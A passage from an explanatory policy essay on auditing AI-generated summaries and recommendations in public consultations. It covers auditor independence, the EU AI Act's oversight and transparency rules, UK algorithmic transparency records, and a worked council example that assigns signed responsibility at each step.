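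The researchers did not ask the students whether they had forgotten those 13 ideas or quietly dropped them. But the method would be useful before a final vote, when members could still bring an idea back. Officials could also use it to see the reasons behind a result. For example, one student went from supporting fossil fuel divestment to neutral after experts raised doubts about feasibility, which a vote count alone would not show.

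The same kind of tool can check what officials do with recommendations. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) suggests using models to question human interpretations as well as to produce summaries. An auditor could ask a model to match each recommendation with the passage in the officials' response that addresses it, then read the unmatched ones. Officials can make this easier by stating, for each recommendation, whether they accept it, why, and whether they had already planned it.

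Beth Simone Noveck's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy, includes a clear connection to decisions among the standards for AI-assisted listening and warns that consultation without one breeds cynicism. Officials can still say no, but this standard requires them to make their refusals easy to find.

### Who should carry out the audit

Vendors know the model version and its instructions and can read the logs, so they can often find the cause of a fault faster than anyone else. They also profit from good results. In Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, 90% of the local leaders surveyed in Bowling Green said they understood the community's wishes better. They estimated that the report had saved them 28 days of work on average, but neither figure measures whether the summaries were accurate.

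Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* adds that 83% of residents surveyed believed the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan, but this measures their expectations, not the quality of the plan. It also describes the 7,700 or more participants as equivalent to one in ten residents of the city, although the conversation covered the whole county, where the figure would be about one in 20. By contrast, the team that built the UK's Consult published an unflattering result. In an early test, the tool matched a senior adviser's choice of themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for two other people.

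The commissioning body understands the policy and holds the original contributions, but it may want a particular answer. Deschutes County's staff, for example, were well placed to know which recommendations fell within the county's powers, but they were also deciding how much work the assembly could create for their employer.

An outside auditor has the least to gain but usually also has the least access. A university or charity is not necessarily independent, since MIT and DemocracyNext both helped run the assembly they later described. In Bowling Green, the local firm Innovation Engine helped run the online conversation, produced the public report, merged the volunteers' recommendations and worked with planners to reorganise the votes. Its experience was probably useful at every stage, but its involvement meant it could not credibly audit the result.

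Ideally, an outside auditor chooses the tests and writes the report, and contracts oblige the vendor and the commissioning body to supply what the tests need, including the contributions with names removed, the AI's instructions, the logs and any drafts that people rejected. Someone other than the official responsible for the policy should appoint the auditor, and the fee should not depend on the findings. The commissioning body should be able to reply to the report but not delay or edit it. If a vendor refuses access, citing commercial secrecy, officials can still use the output as background evidence but should not give it a higher standing.

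### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

Most deliberation tools seem to fall outside the Act's high-risk category, which includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. A tool that summarises comments for a city council does not obviously do that, though one that writes a group statement to persuade voters before a referendum comes much closer. The category also includes emotion recognition, so a platform that inferred distress from participants' faces or voices could be high-risk, while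 one that only read their text would not be high-risk on that ground.

Article 50, on transparency, applies more widely. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, including an AI facilitator or interviewer, unless this is obvious. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that an AI produced it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A council that checks and signs an AI summary may therefore have no duty under this rule to label it, but organisers should label it anyway.

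These transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to start the same day, but the EU moved to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as these. Anyone planning to use a high-risk tool should confirm the new date before relying on the delay.

### What UK officials must publish and consider

The UK government has a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use. Government policy requires central departments to publish records for tools that interact directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. This is not a general legal duty, and local councils can choose whether to take part.

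The record for Consult, which DSIT published in May 2025, names the responsible director, the model, the tests and the main risks. That version is outdated because it describes a tool in early development with a few test users, and departments went on to use Consult on consultations with tens of thousands of responses. A general record also cannot show what happened in one consultation, such as which themes reviewers corrected.

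According to the record, the tool has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. Departments handle complaints in their own ways. Although the tool does not decide anything itself, a wrong count can still influence a decision, and the person whose response was misread may never find out. Each consultation report should therefore name someone who can look up how the AI classified a response and correct any error.

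Older law on public consultation may matter more. English courts expect officials who consult the public to give "conscientious consideration" to the responses before deciding, and can quash a decision if they do not. DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about how officials can use AI and still properly read and consider every response. An official who kept the originals, checked a sample blind and read the unusual cases in full would have a far better defence than one who read only a summary. Even so, processing responses with software is not consideration in the sense the courts mean, so that duty stays with the person making the decision.

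### From draft to decision

The high-street example, with its 1,000 comments on removing the parking, shows how these duties could fit together. This time the AI drafts recommendations instead of a summary.

1. Before the consultation opens, the council votes to answer every recommendation within 60 days. The council leader signs this commitment.
2. When it closes, the facilitator signs a record of how people took part, how many did, and any problems.
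3. The AI drafts four recommendations. A reviewer checks them against a blind sample of comments, corrects them and signs a list of the changes.
4. An outside auditor tests the draft and finds that it ignores the 80 comments about parking for late shifts. The reviewer adds a fifth recommendation, for evening parking permits, and signs the new version. The auditor tests it again and signs the audit report.
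5. Participants vote on each recommendation separately. The council's clerk, who has no part in transport policy, signs the count and attaches any dissenting notes.
6. The head of transport drafts and signs a reply to each recommendation, with reasons, costs and whether the council had already planned to do it.
7. Councillors debate the replies in public and vote. The councillor responsible for transport signs the decision.
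8. The clerk publishes the decision with all the earlier documents and a date for a progress report, and signs to confirm that nothing is missing.

Each person answers only for what they signed. The reviewer answers for whether the text reflects the comments, not for whether removing the parking is wise. The head of transport has to cite evidence that someone else can check, and cannot give "the AI found little demand" as a reason.

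Suppose the councillors accept four recommendations and reject the evening permits because enforcing them would cost too much. The late-shift workers lose, but they know who rejected the permits and why. They can challenge the cost estimate, ask about it again when the progress report is due, and vote against the councillors at the next election. If the auditor had not noticed the gap in step 4, the councillors would not have had to give them a reason.
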